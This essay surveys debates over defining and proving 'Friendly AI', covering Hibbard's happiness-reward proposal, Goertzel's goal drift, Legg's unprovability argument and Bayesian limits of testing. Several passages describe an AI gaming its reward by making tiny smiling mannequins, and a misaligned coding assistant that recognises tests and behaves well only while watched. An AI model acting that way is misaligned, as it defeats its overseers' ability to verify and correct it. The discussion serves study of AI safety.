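He then listed six assumptions that he thought lay behind Hibbard's politics, and rejected all of them. Hibbard answered each one the next day.

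| What Yudkowsky took Hibbard to assume | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are powerful tools that amplify their users' short-term goals. | He never said "short-term". Intelligence includes understanding the long-term effects of one's behaviour. |
| An AI's power is proportional to the computing resources behind it, and everyone has much the same kind of AI. | Power depends on computing and on efficient algorithms, and powerful organisations will get hold of the algorithms. |
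| AI improves gradually, with no seed AI, no sudden leap and no "first" AI. | He asked where this came from, since his book discusses how to train young AIs and how AI will evolve. |
| Anyone can give an AI any morality, and doing so is easy. | He never said that building safe AI is easy. |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. | Government workers already regulate nuclear energy. Regulating AI won't be simple, but without it AI will be unsafe. |
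| Officials can understand the choices that matter, and the public's quarrel with developers over those choices matters more than the developers' greater skill. | An AI built for profit may enrich its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory may kill many people. |

Hibbard's answer to the first item is surprisingly mild, since he objected only to the word "short-term". But further down he described an AI as an information process with values that it tries to satisfy, and people don't describe tools that way. He also wrote that safety is best ensured through an AI's values. So he agreed with Yudkowsky that safety is a property of the AI itself, and he wanted regulation because he expected the owners to choose the wrong values. His argument hardly involves people who only use a finished AI.

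His answer to the third item avoids the question of how quickly AI would become superintelligent, which most of the other items depend on. Yearly inspections might work if it takes decades, but not if it takes days. Goertzel, who followed the exchange, suggested that this speed was a key point of disagreement, and he seems to have been right. Yudkowsky said that he wasn't worried about programs that have large social effects but can't rapidly improve themselves. If officials could understand such a program and the public disagreed about its effects, he might dismiss the matter as "ordinary politics".

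Yudkowsky and Hibbard both had a point. Yudkowsky said that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers understood enough to have written them themselves. If so, no official could certify a design in 2003. But an official could refuse to license a design until somebody explained why it was safe. Hibbard's example was that Americans had stopped building new nuclear plants because they doubted that the plants were safe. They could doubt this without knowing how to design a reactor.

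Yudkowsky conceded that a young Friendly AI shouldn't be acting in the real world at all, and that if it had to, it might as well do what the programmer says, perhaps with a veto of its own. He would trust a programmer more than an infant AI, which implies that people's safety at that stage depends mostly on the programmer.

### Tiny mannequins

Later that month Yudkowsky attacked Hibbard's proposal. He considered an AI that values happiness as shown in human faces, voices and body language, which experts in human behaviour have trained it to recognise. He argued that a drug that makes everyone look blissful would satisfy the AI, and so would quintillions of tiny manufactured mannequins. The AI would seem to work well as long as it couldn't replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight if it tried.

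Hibbard replied that only a simple machine, which reacts to each stimulus as it comes, would behave like that. An intelligent machine would build a model of the world and learn from it that happy people tend to have loving families, enough food, freedom and friends, while unhappy people may be lonely, ill or addicted to drugs. Babies start with simple values about warmth, milk and smiles, and come to love their mothers. He said the sound of happiness in his wife's voice was a simple value of this kind for him, yet he had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

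Hibbard's tape recorder example is a good one, but it may count against him. He wouldn't accept the recorder as a substitute for his wife, because he cares about her and her voice tells him how she is. An AI that cared only about the sound would find the recorder just as good, and easier to run. A better model of the world would help such an AI find the recorder, but wouldn't give it a reason to prefer the wife. Hibbard's argument requires learning to turn a liking for a sign of happiness into a liking for happiness itself. This does seem to happen in many people, though drug addicts show that it doesn't always, and he gave no reason to expect it in a machine with a different design.

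Hibbard fairly objected that the same argument works against any definition that refers to something an AI can observe. The Institute avoided this problem by leaving its key words undefined, but an unscrupulous owner could then define them as he liked. So a regulator seems to have to choose between a rule that a superintelligence could satisfy in some horrible way and a rule too vague to enforce.

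Hibbard and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in June 2006, after Yudkowsky used the smiley-face example against Hibbard's 2001 proposal in a draft chapter. Hibbard repeated that a superintelligence could tell smiley faces from people. Yudkowsky replied that training could still produce the goal of making such faces, because trainers can correct only what an AI does during training. A young AI can't make trillions of tiny faces, so nobody gets the chance to tell it that they don't count. By the time it can make them, the faces greatly outnumber the people frowning at it. Yudkowsky thought this was a general problem for learning from labelled examples or from rewards, and said that Hibbard hadn't shown any algorithm that avoids it. Hibbard denied that Yudkowsky had demonstrated a general problem.

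By then Hibbard had changed the design. In a 2004 paper, he proposed that the machine should keep learning what people and happiness are, and that agreement from the humans it currently recognises should reinforce this learning. A separate process would learn how to act, with human happiness as its reward. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two designs, but the new one is better in at least one way, because living people could go on correcting the machine's idea of happiness, so an early error needn't be permanent. However, the machine also learns which things are people, and if it ever came to count the mannequins, they too would influence what it learns about happiness.

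Yudkowsky later generalized the objection. *Dreams of Friendliness* argues that a superintelligence will look for ways to reach its goals that its designers did not have in mind. The objection is that Hibbard's training method gives little assurance of producing an AI that really values long-term human happiness. Such an AI might still be safe, at least for anyone who thinks happiness is what matters, so the objection does not refute Hibbard's basic idea.

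### Goertzel: Friendliness in a web of goals

Yudkowsky had asked Goertzel to describe the goal system of Novamente, the AI Goertzel was building. Goertzel (2002) replied in *Novamente goal system* by posting a rough section on Friendly AI from an unfinished book.

Novamente stored knowledge as a network of nodes and links. Each goal was a node, and one was called MaximizeFriendliness. Novamente had no built-in hierarchy like the one in Yudkowsky's design, but Goertzel thought suitable settings could produce much the same effect. The programmers would constantly feed activation to the MaximizeFriendliness node, giving it a strong influence on the system's behavior. They would also encourage links that marked other goals as special cases of it. The system would then keep trying to represent its other goals as ways of being Friendly.

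Goertzel doubted that an AI would stay Friendly as it kept rewriting itself. Suppose the AI rewrites itself to stay Friendly, but makes a small error that leaves it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. It will use that worse judgement to guide the next rewrite, which may make it worse again. He thought such an error was almost inevitable. Even without one, the AI's idea of Friendliness might drift slowly through a series of successful changes. Yudkowsky expected that an AI clever enough to rewrite itself would be clever enough to avoid this, but Goertzel was less sure.

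The obvious remedy is to give the AI a second goal of keeping its concept of Friendliness from changing much. Goertzel thought this would be very hard, because every concept in a mind gets its meaning from its relations to the others. An AI could keep the rule "avoid involuntary harm" word for word as it repeatedly rewrote itself, while its understanding of "involuntary" shifted until the rule permitted almost anything.

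He tentatively suggested that an AI might keep a human idea of Friendliness if it belonged to a community of Friendly humans. People who often talk to each other tend to keep using concepts in the same way, which is a large part of what a culture is. He admitted that belonging to such a community was no panacea.

The suggestion is interesting because errors need not add up if something keeps correcting them. But it works only if the AI talks to people more often than it changes, so people could do little to correct an AI that rewrites itself every few seconds. An AI much more persuasive than its friends could also influence them instead, and the whole community might drift together without anyone noticing.

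It also changes what "Friendly" describes. If an AI stays Friendly only when it interacts with good people, two copies of the same program could start out equally Friendly and end up very different, depending on who talks to them. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wanted a mind that would stay good in any environment.

### Nine ways to improve the odds

Ten years later Goertzel had given up on certainty altogether. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, wrote that nobody could guarantee the behaviour of minds far more capable than our own. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can handle the full range of problems instead of one kind.) Their aim was to create systems "significantly more likely than not to be Friendly". For what that means they drew on Goertzel's three values of joy, growth and freedom, under which an AI promotes people's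 joy and growth and respects their choices. They recommended nine things:

1. Build the AI so that it can acquire every kind of ethical knowledge people have, including habits, fellow feeling and memories of similar cases as well as explicit rules.
2. Teach it ethics through practice and example, at a level it can follow. A lecture on justice won't help an AI that hasn't yet learned to share.
3. Give it stable top-level goals, and have it derive the rest from them.
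4. Keep the first rounds of self-improvement fairly slow, with people closely involved.
5. Connect it to the "Global Brain", meaning humanity and its computers and networks taken together, so that a great many people can teach it.
6. Develop ways for people with opposed views to work out values that they can all accept.
7. Create a community of AIs, so that if one goes wrong the others can correct it.
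8. Advance the theory of AI ethics along with the software, and revise each in the light of the other.
9. Start sooner, because the same ideas lead to slower progress on slower computers, which leaves more time to think.

Only two of these, the faculties and the goals, concern the AI's design. The others concern its upbringing, its surroundings or what people do while building it.

Goertzel had moved closer to Yudkowsky on goals. In 2002 he described a goal hierarchy as something Novamente could imitate, and now he and Pitt recommended one. They thought it safer than copying human motivation, since people who gain great power without oversight often abuse it. But they wanted explicit goals to govern a large part of what the AI does, not all of it. They expected the room left for spontaneous activity to alarm anyone who hoped for a proof.

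They also proposed an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition, in which people would work out their shared values themselves, using better internet tools, instead of leaving the task to a program. They modelled this on a negotiation method that had helped to end apartheid peacefully, in which opponents explore possible futures together in detail. The result is supposed to blend the different views rather than average them, keeping enough of each for everyone to accept it. This seems easier to trust than a machine's estimate of what people would want, though it would take far longer. A method that worked for the leaders of one country also may not work for several billion people.

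Some of the other recommendations have weaknesses, one of which the two admitted. A community of AIs offers little protection if one member suddenly becomes much more capable than the rest. Starting sooner gives theorists something to study while computers are still slow, but if it succeeds, it also brings the dangerous machine closer.

Goertzel and Pitt, unlike Hibbard, expected little from governments. They doubted that any law could separate general AI from the useful, narrow kind that runs search engines and trading systems, and they thought a country that banned research would lose it to others. They preferred to develop AI in the open, where more people could find its faults, though they knew this would also give the code to anyone with selfish or evil purposes. They mentioned a view that moderately advanced AI in the hands of a bad person is more dangerous than highly advanced AI that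 goes wrong by itself. They answered that terrorists had so far made little use of the dangerous knowledge already available to them, but admitted that nobody could say how long this would last.

### The Scary Idea

By then Goertzel had also attacked the Institute's case for insisting on a proof. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea*, complained that he had found no clear statement of it anywhere, although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. He therefore put one together himself. As *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes him, the idea was that building advanced AI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" would very probably end the human race. The argument runs roughly as follows:

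1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans.
2. An AI that starts with roughly human values is likely to move away from them quickly.
3. Once an AI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff", in which it improves itself very fast, is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. So an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design will probably become superhuman with values that leave no room for us.

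Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense given its premises, but he didn't accept them. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, he dismissed the point about random minds as irrelevant because nobody was proposing to build one.

He is right about that, and the first premise alone supports little, because the chance that a random mind would be friendly isn't the chance that a carefully designed one would be. But the Institute's side could restate the premise without random minds. The title of a draft written in reply, *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, suggests how. If human concepts are hard to convey to a machine, a designer who carefully tries to make it friendly may still fail. Hibbard's mannequins are an example, since he certainly intended something good. The dispute is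 then about how large an error people could survive and whether they could try again. In his nine methods, Goertzel assumes that they could try many times.

### Legg: what nobody can prove

Legg questioned whether a proof of friendliness was possible. In September 2006, while still a student, he wrote two blog posts, *Friendly AI is bunk* and *Unprovability of friendly AI*. The proof he sketched there failed, but Goertzel and Pitt later cited both posts for the more modest point that the goal of Friendliness is harder to formalize than it seems. Legg (2006) made a stronger argument in a mathematical paper, *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, which showed that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematics can prove about intelligent systems.

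His paper is about predictors, programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if its guesses are always right from some point on. The complexity of a sequence, or of a predictor, is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

The first step shows that powerful predictors must be complex. For any predictor, one can write a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each digit it predicts. The predictor will get every digit of the resulting sequence wrong. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must therefore be about that complex itself.

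The second step uses a relative of Gödel's theorem, due to the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. For any consistent set of axioms of the usual kind, there is a level of complexity that nobody can use those axioms to prove a particular thing exceeds, even though nearly everything does. A proof that a particular predictor can learn all sequences up to a very high level of complexity would also prove that the predictor is very complex. So above a certain level no such proof exists, even though predictors that powerful do.

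This is a better argument than Hibbard's later appeal to Gödel, in which he never identified the truth that was supposed to be unprovable. Legg does identify one in his theorem, and it seems to be a problem for Friendly AI, because a proof that a system is both enormously intelligent and Friendly is also a proof that it is enormously intelligent.

A designer may only need to prove that the system is safe if it is very intelligent, which leaves open how intelligent it is. Programmers do something similar when they prove that a program never writes to a certain file, without proving that it does its job well. How much this helps depends on whether the AI has to be harmless or greatly beneficial. Legg's theorem doesn't rule out a proof of harmlessness, because an AI can be harmless without being intelligent. The theorem may well rule out a proof of great benefit, since an AI has to be competent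 to do people much good.

Another common argument starts from Alan Turing's halting problem. Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop, and similar reasoning shows that no procedure can tell whether it will do harm. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, correctly replies that a developer has to understand only one AI. People routinely predict some of what a particular piece of code will do, and they can write code so that it is easier to check.

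Powell (2009), in *Alan Turing's results are profound, but not relevant here*, replied more briefly that the halting problem is unsolvable only for computers with infinite memory. On a real computer, you could in principle list every state the machine can be in and check whether it ever repeats one. This is true but impractical, because a single kilobyte of memory has 2<sup>8192</sup> possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

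The most serious obstacles to a proof may be more philosophical and physical than mathematical. Goertzel and Pitt pointed out that somebody would have to define Friendliness formally, which moral philosophers have failed to do for morality in general. A proof about the AI's effects on the physical world would also need a formal description of that world, and physics doesn't yet have a complete and consistent theory to provide one. A proof about only the AI's code would avoid this second problem, but it wouldn't show how the AI will affect people.

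### Was certainty ever the aim?

*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a post on LessWrong, warned that the Institute's eventual proof of Friendliness might be wrong, and that people building AIs by rougher methods needed safety measures too. Yudkowsky replied that Friendly AI was about avoiding designs in which each self-modification adds an independent chance of spoiling the AI's goals, not about achieving some imaginary 100% safety.

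Suppose an AI has a one-in-a-million chance of making a fatal error each time it modifies itself. The chance that its goals survive is about 37% after a million modifications, about one in 22,000 after ten million, and practically zero after a billion, the number Yudkowsky had in mind. A designer who guesses that a rough method has a 40% chance of working may have considered only the first few modifications. Yudkowsky thought that exact methods could help because a computer chip behaves predictably, so an AI might be able to verify that a change to its code is harmless.

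This is a quantified version of Goertzel's worry about drift, but the two men drew different conclusions from it. Goertzel thought the AI would need people around it to correct it, while Yudkowsky thought it had to stop making errors of this kind. Yudkowsky's figures are hard to dispute if the errors are independent and nobody can repair them. They don't apply if people can notice a fault and undo it, but he denied that people could do this with something much cleverer than themselves.

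His own remedy also faced a Gödelian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied AIs that approve the construction of very similar successors with the same goals. Suppose an AI will build a successor only if it can prove that the successor is safe, and the successor will act only if it can prove that its action is safe. The first AI then has to trust that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same proof system, the first AI has to trust its own system, but by Löb's theorem a consistent system can't prove that everything it proves is true. Each successor could be given a weaker system than its parent's, but over many rounds of self-improvement the system would soon become too weak. The problem isn't necessarily fatal, but it arises for even the most trivial change.

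Legg's practical objection was that the Institute would be too late. Commenting in 2008 on Yudkowsky's post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he described the Institute's plan as solving Friendliness first and building a powerful AI afterwards. He thought that anyone who tried this without a concrete design would miss important things. He also argued that the Institute was a small group attempting a harder version of the problem than its many rivals, with fewer methods, so it was unlikely to finish first and its work would then probably make no difference. If somebody was going to switch on a superintelligence, he preferred one that would probably kill us to one that almost certainly would, so his policy was to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible.

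Yudkowsky answered that "Do the right thing" is the AI itself, not a part one can add to it. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, argued that there was no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner than one's rivals. He also used "provably" loosely, writing that a plan its makers know to have a 1% chance of success is "provably" safe with 1% probability, and that they should use it if doom is otherwise 99.9% likely. Yudkowsky, apparently referring to Nesov's comments, joked that someone was channelling him.

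If that is what proof means, Yudkowsky and Legg were closer than they sounded. Both would accept a risky machine when the alternative was worse, as Yudkowsky's "navigational" test of 2001 allowed. They disagreed about whether anyone can know the odds. Legg was willing to work with a rough sense that one design is safer than another, while Yudkowsky thought such estimates were worthless unless the people making them understood why the design would work. He still rejects the idea that he is asking for perfection. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the situation to a car careening out of control, not to one with faulty seatbelts.

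### What has the property, and how much is enough

Hibbard's definition is the closest to Yudkowsky's. He also defines safety by the AI's values, and differs mainly in naming one value, happiness, and in expecting that the public will have to force the AI's owners to adopt it. He treats regulation as a way to get a safe AI, not as part of what makes it safe, so if a company built an AI that truly loved everyone when no law required it, Hibbard would have no reason to call it unsafe.

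Goertzel can't separate the system from its use so easily. If an AI's idea of Friendliness depends on whom it talks to, people who want to know whether it is Friendly have to consider whom it talks to as well as its code, and may have to check again later. He asks only that the AI be more likely than not to turn out well. That is a very low standard for a machine that could kill everyone, and it makes sense only if, as he believed, progress will be slow enough for people to correct what goes wrong.

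Under Legg's rule, as under Yudkowsky's navigational test, how safe the first powerful AI has to be depends on the alternative, not on a fixed standard. By that rule it might even be right to switch on a machine that will probably kill us, though it would be strange to call that machine Friendly.

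## Good results or good design: can an AI be Friendly by luck?

Goertzel and Legg rated an AI by its chances of turning out well. A simpler test would be to wait and see whether the AI helps or harms people, and call it Friendly if it helps. The LessWrong wiki seemed to define the term this way in 2009, when its entry described a Friendly AI as an artificial general intelligence with "a positive rather than negative effect on humanity". Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* used almost the same words in January 2013.

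### The coin-flip AI

In LessWrong Wiki's *Talk:Friendly artificial intelligence* (2009), the discussion page for the entry, a contributor called Anonym objected on 1 November that the entry's definition counted an AI as Friendly if it had a good effect, regardless of why people had benefited or how easily things could have gone differently. Anonym wanted the definition to require that the AI's design made good effects very probable. Another editor, Zack M. Davis, agreed and offered to change the page. Vladimir Nesov then restored the old wording, commenting that the impossibility of achieving Friendliness by luck was "a conclusion down the road, not definition".

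Nesov had a good reason to keep design out of the definition. The Singularity Institute claimed that only a carefully designed AI would be good for people, while Goertzel put much of his trust in an AI's upbringing and the company it keeps. If "Friendly" meant "reliably good because of its design", the Institute would win part of that dispute by definition.

In May 2010 Anonym came back with a counterexample. An AI first flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the AI destroys humanity, and if it lands tails, the AI solves an outstanding mathematical conjecture. Either way, it then destroys itself. By the wiki's definition, this AI is Friendly if the coin lands tails. Anonym thought a term that could apply to such a machine wasn't worth having.

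A more ordinary program that shuffles five names at random and prints them has the same defect. About once in 120 runs, the names will come out in alphabetical order, just as they would from a sorting program. But nobody would call it a sorting program, even on those runs.

Nesov didn't defend the verdict that Anonym had drawn from the definition. He wrote that an AI that has already decided to do good is good and one that has decided to do evil is bad, but the AI that has yet to flip the coin is bad on the whole. In his view, a system is judged by what one expects of it, not by what happened afterward. The actual outcome isn't a property of the system, so it can't make the system Friendly. He added that "positive effect" was a simplification, and that merely solving a conjecture would fall far short of Friendliness anyway.

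Anonym replied that Nesov had conceded the point, because effects alone don't decide the matter if expectations do. Nesov repeated that the wording was a simplification, and invited Anonym to improve it if the new version was as easy to understand. He compared the wording to the site's slogan that rationalists win, which means that good reasoning tends to succeed, not that every lottery winner reasoned well.

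By the end, they agreed that the coin-flip AI isn't Friendly, even if the coin is going to land tails. They still disagreed about how to word an introduction for newcomers. They also left open the harder questions of how good the expectation has to be and whose expectation counts.

### Expected by whom, and how strongly

Anonym asked for a very high probability of good effects, whereas Nesov weighed the good against the bad. These standards can lead to different judgments. Suppose one AI does 1 unit of good every day. Another does 2 units of good on 999 days out of 1,000 and 998 units of harm on the remaining day. Both average 1 unit of net good a day, so anyone who looks only at the average will rate them equally.

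*Admissibility Alignment* (2026) avoids this mistake by treating alignment as a property of the whole spread of outcomes a system's choices lead to. Evaluators simulate the system's decisions many times and count how often it breaks a rule or causes a rare disaster. In the paper's stress tests, systems that were equally good at prediction behaved very differently in the worst cases. Worst cases are surely the right thing to examine when the worst case is human extinction, but a simulation can cover only the disasters that somebody thought to include.

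The other question is whose expectation matters. Someone who has read the coin-flip AI's code gives it a 50% chance of doing good, while someone who has only chatted with it and found it charming might say 99%. If friendliness depended on what each of them expected, the AI would be Friendly for one and not for the other, and Leitl would be right to complain that the meaning of "friendly" changes with the observer. It makes more sense to use the expectation of someone who fully understands the design, which for this AI is 50% regardless of who is judging it.

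In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) also argues against judging by hindsight. If every harmful result counts as misalignment, then misalignment can explain any failure, and no test can refute the explanation. He imagines an AI that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. People at the time would have had good reason to call it aligned. If Transformers later did severe harm, judging by results would mean calling that AI misaligned after the fact. Großmann prefers the standard used in negligence law, which is based on what was knowable when somebody acted.

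This seems right for judging people, but it applies less well to machines. A mechanic who couldn't have seen a crack in a brake isn't negligent, but the brake is still unsafe. Similarly, a developer might have had every reason to think an AI was Friendly and still have been wrong.

Confusing what a machine will do with what people know about it can also make poor odds look better than they are. In January 2004 Goertzel suggested to Yudkowsky that an AI with a 20% or even 1% chance of being Friendly might be much easier to build than one with a 99.99% chance, in which case it would make sense to spread AIs widely through space. Yudkowsky replied that this was like trying to build a machine with a 1% chance of being an internal combustion engine. He thought such a number would only express the maker's ignorance, because working out the true chance would take far more skill than building an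 AI that was almost certain to be Friendly. Similarly, someone who is 95% sure that 2 + 2 = 4 doesn't think it is true 19 times out of 20.

The coin-flip AI leaves its conduct to chance. But suppose some careless programmers who don't know how to make an AI Friendly happen to hit on a design that reliably does good. They were lucky, but the AI's good conduct no longer depends on luck. So an AI can be Friendly by luck if the luck was in how it got its design, but not if the luck is in what the design goes on to do.

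### How much a good result proves

The careless programmers wouldn't know what they had built. They could try to find out by watching it, because good results are evidence of a good design even if they aren't what makes an AI Friendly.

Suppose an AI is equally likely to have one of two designs. The reliable design behaves well 99% of the time and the unreliable one 50% of the time. The AI is given a task and behaves well. Out of 200 AIs given that task, we would expect 100 to have the reliable design, of which 99 would behave well, and 100 to have the unreliable design, of which 50 would behave well. So the chance that this AI has the reliable design is now 99 out of 149, or about 66%.

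Each further good result multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.50, or 1.98. After ten independent good results, the odds are about 926 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%. A single bad result at the start would have cut the probability from 50% to about 2%.

Confidence also depends on the starting odds. Someone who thinks that only one design in a thousand is reliable will be just 48% confident that this one is after the same ten results. This may be part of why Yudkowsky and Goertzel could look at the same well-behaved program and draw different conclusions.

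Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) give a larger example in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*. A company's coding assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. If it is aligned, it always tries to write secure code. If it is misaligned, it writes code with a security hole 1% of the time. The company runs 1,000 tests and finds no holes. The odds that the assistant is misaligned fall from even to less than 1 in 20,000, but if it is misaligned, it would still produce about 100 security holes over the next 10,000 uses.

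Kovařík and colleagues call this a naive argument for safety, because it assumes that a misaligned AI behaves the same way in tests as in use. If the AI can tell the difference, it may pass every test whether it is aligned or not, and then even 1,000 passes don't change the odds that it is aligned. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, had software that detected emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. This can also happen without any plan to deceive. In one experiment they describe, researchers evolved digital organisms and tried to weed out those that replicated too fast by checking them in particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and fast in all the others.

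The calculation also assumes that the results are independent. Yudkowsky made fun of this assumption in his reply to Goertzel. A man puts a lottery ticket under a hat and reckons that he has a 20% chance of seeing the winning number each time he lifts the hat. He plans to lift it 20 times, which by his arithmetic gives him a 99% chance of winning. But the ticket is the same each time, so looking again doesn't improve his chances. Similarly, a million copies of a bad AI don't get a million separate chances to be Friendly. Ten good answers to nearly the same question may also be little better as evidence than one.

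Even honest, independent tests can't distinguish the two designs if the system is too weak for its design to affect its behavior. Suppose the AI can't do any serious harm yet, so both designs behave well 99% of the time. Each good result multiplies the odds by 1, and after a million of them the probability is still 50%. Hibbard's happiness-maximizing AI would be in this position until it could manufacture mannequins.

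*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes the same point about dispositions in general, arguing that outputs in a sample of conditions don't reveal which disposition produced them. The paper proposes a sustained interference with a system's internal states, followed by a period without it. A system with the right disposition should then return by itself to conduct that suits the situation, while one that merely complies should settle into whatever satisfies its evaluators. If both recover in the same way, the test hasn't distinguished them. Looking for this difference is sensible, because a test can change the odds that a system has one design rather than the other only if the two designs would pass it at different rates.

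The worst case is a decisive trial that happens only once. Suppose people think they are equally likely to have a coin-flip AI or one that always solves the conjecture. If the AI solves it, they can be two-thirds confident that they had the safer one, but by then it has destroyed itself and the information is useless. If it was a coin-flip AI and the coin landed heads, nobody is left to record the failure, so a record of such trials could contain only successes.

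In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky recalled telling other researchers how small a target they had to hit. They asked how he could be so sure they wouldn't win the lottery. He compared going ahead to stepping on ground that might contain a landmine. Clever arguments for taking the step don't affect whether there is a mine, so he concluded that he should wait until he knew the ground was safe.

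That is good advice if the first serious mistake is fatal. But the calculation is useful again if people can survive their mistakes and learn from them, as Goertzel expected, and if the AI's conduct at each stage helps predict its conduct at the next.

### The wiki's later definitions

The wiki's editors eventually changed the definition. One version in the edit history on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for AI safety research, gave "Friendly AI" two meanings. The general sense covered any artificial general intelligence with a positive effect on humanity, while the specific sense covered only the designs that Yudkowsky considered the only ones that could be expected to have such an effect. The entry used the general sense, so readers could still ask whether he was right about the designs.

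*Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"*, a post on LessWrong, showed why it helps to keep such meanings separate. Its author had found papers that defined the term as an AI "designed to be of low risk" and as one with a stable, desirable utility function, which is a numerical score for outcomes that the AI tries to maximize. The paper with the low-risk definition argued that anyone who could design a friendly oracle could probably design a friendly AI that wasn't restricted to answering questions. This doesn't follow if "friendly" means low risk, since the restriction may be what keeps the risk low. It does make sense if "friendly" means having a safe utility function, which one of the paper's authors said was the intended meaning. The post warned that people could slip from a broad definition to a narrow one without arguing for the narrow one. This is close to Nesov's reason for keeping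 design out of the definition.

The two meanings didn't last, and LessWrong Wiki's *Friendly artificial intelligence* gives the later definition: a superintelligence, or "really powerful optimization process", that produces good outcomes and not harmful ones. The entry still doesn't mention probability, but calling the AI an optimization process partly answers Anonym. Such a process steers events towards particular outcomes, and a coin-flip AI doesn't steer towards what is good for people.

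An earlier version had also classed every general AI that wasn't Friendly as Unfriendly. The editors dropped that sentence and listed three kinds of AI that are neither:

- AIs too weak to count as superintelligences. The editors assigned their safety mainly to machine ethics, a separate field.
- AIs that don't aim strongly and consistently at good or harmful outcomes, or do so only depending on how their human operators use them. The example is a safe oracle.
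- AIs that are dangerous now but will eventually make themselves Friendly by changing their own design. The entry calls these "Proto-Friendly".

The editors later became more cautious about the first two. According to the edit history of LessWrong's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, they added that some people saw serious risks even in roughly human-level AIs, and changed "safe Oracle AIs" to "hypothetical safe Oracle AIs".

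An AI classed as "neither" can still be dangerous. The coin-flip AI seems to belong with the AIs that have no consistent aim, although it is as likely as not to kill everyone. A Proto-Friendly AI is dangerous by definition, and people can't observe in advance that it will turn out well. They have to base that expectation on its design, as Nesov and Anonym agreed they should.

In his own 2015 wiki entry, Yudkowsky also allows for AIs that are neither Friendly nor UnFriendly, but he classifies an AI by its aims. An UnFriendly AI specifically doesn't aim at humane objectives, such as one whose only goal is to make paperclips. A "Genie" that considers only short-term objectives is neither.

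The entry excludes AIs whose effects depend on their operators, which matters most for everyday uses. The system that wrote letters for both the bank customer and the swindler is one such AI, and it is also far too weak to be a superintelligence. By the wiki's later definition, it was neither Friendly nor Unfriendly on either day, and predicting whether it will do good or harm requires knowing who is using it.

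## The view that safety lies in how an AI is used

The wiki treated AIs whose effects depend on their operators as a special case. Many people think such AIs are the normal case, and that asking whether an AI is friendly makes no more sense than asking whether a kitchen knife is. Philosophers argued about knives and guns in this way long before chatbots existed.

### Where are the values?

According to the value-neutrality thesis, only the uses of a technology can be good or bad, not the technology itself. Someone can use the same knife to murder an innocent person or to peel an orange for a starving one. Miller reports in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* that philosophers of technology now widely reject the thesis, although it is still common among the public and the people who build technology. A 2017 essay published by IEET, a technology think tank, points out that the thesis seems to absolve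 builders of responsibility for what their inventions do, which helps explain why they like it. Philosophers seldom defend it explicitly, and Heyndels (2023) names Joseph Pitt as the clear exception.

Pitt set out his defence in a 2014 paper named after the slogan "Guns don't kill, people kill". In Miller's reconstruction, it goes like this:

1. If an artifact contains values in any interesting sense, people must be able to find them in it by observation.
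2. They can't.
3. So artifacts contain values only in a trivial sense, or not at all.

Pitt's main example is the bridges over the Long Island parkways. In 1980 the political theorist Langdon Winner wrote that Robert Moses, a New York planner, had built them too low for buses in order to keep Black people who travelled by bus away from the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but Pitt's reply doesn't depend on whether it is true. He imagines a drawing of one of the bridges and asks where on it the value is. The drawing gives the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing marks one as a value and the other as ordinary engineering. He also asks whose values an object would hold. A university's president may see the football stadium as a source of prestige, while a player sees it as a step towards a professional career. Both points rest on Pitt's definition of a value as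 somebody's endorsement of a state of affairs, which motivates what they do, and a bridge doesn't endorse anything.

Pitt's challenge looks even harder to meet for an AI model, because a model is a very long list of numbers and nobody could pick out the one that stands for honesty. But Pitt looks for the values in a drawing, and he could also look at what the object does. Watching the traffic is enough to see that cars get under the bridge and buses don't. In the same way, someone can send a model a thousand requests and see which ones it refuses.

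The standard objection to the thesis is to give counterexamples like Winner's. Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, whom Miller quotes, use the example of a sea dike, whose function of protecting people from floods is hard to separate from the value of safety. Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that a gun turns the person holding it into a potential gunman. Miller is less sure of this example because people experience carrying a gun differently. He carried an M-16 for about three years of military service and felt as though he were carrying a heavy broomstick, whereas Geoffrey Canada, who carried a gun as a teenager in the South Bronx, felt like a superhero.

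Miller rejects both of Pitt's premises. He argues that values can be present without being noticed, and may work better that way. For example, bars that divide a city bench into seats stop homeless people from sleeping on it, and most passers-by never think about them. His test for finding such values is that an artifact embodies a value if a function involves that value, the artifact needs certain features to perform the function well, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features.

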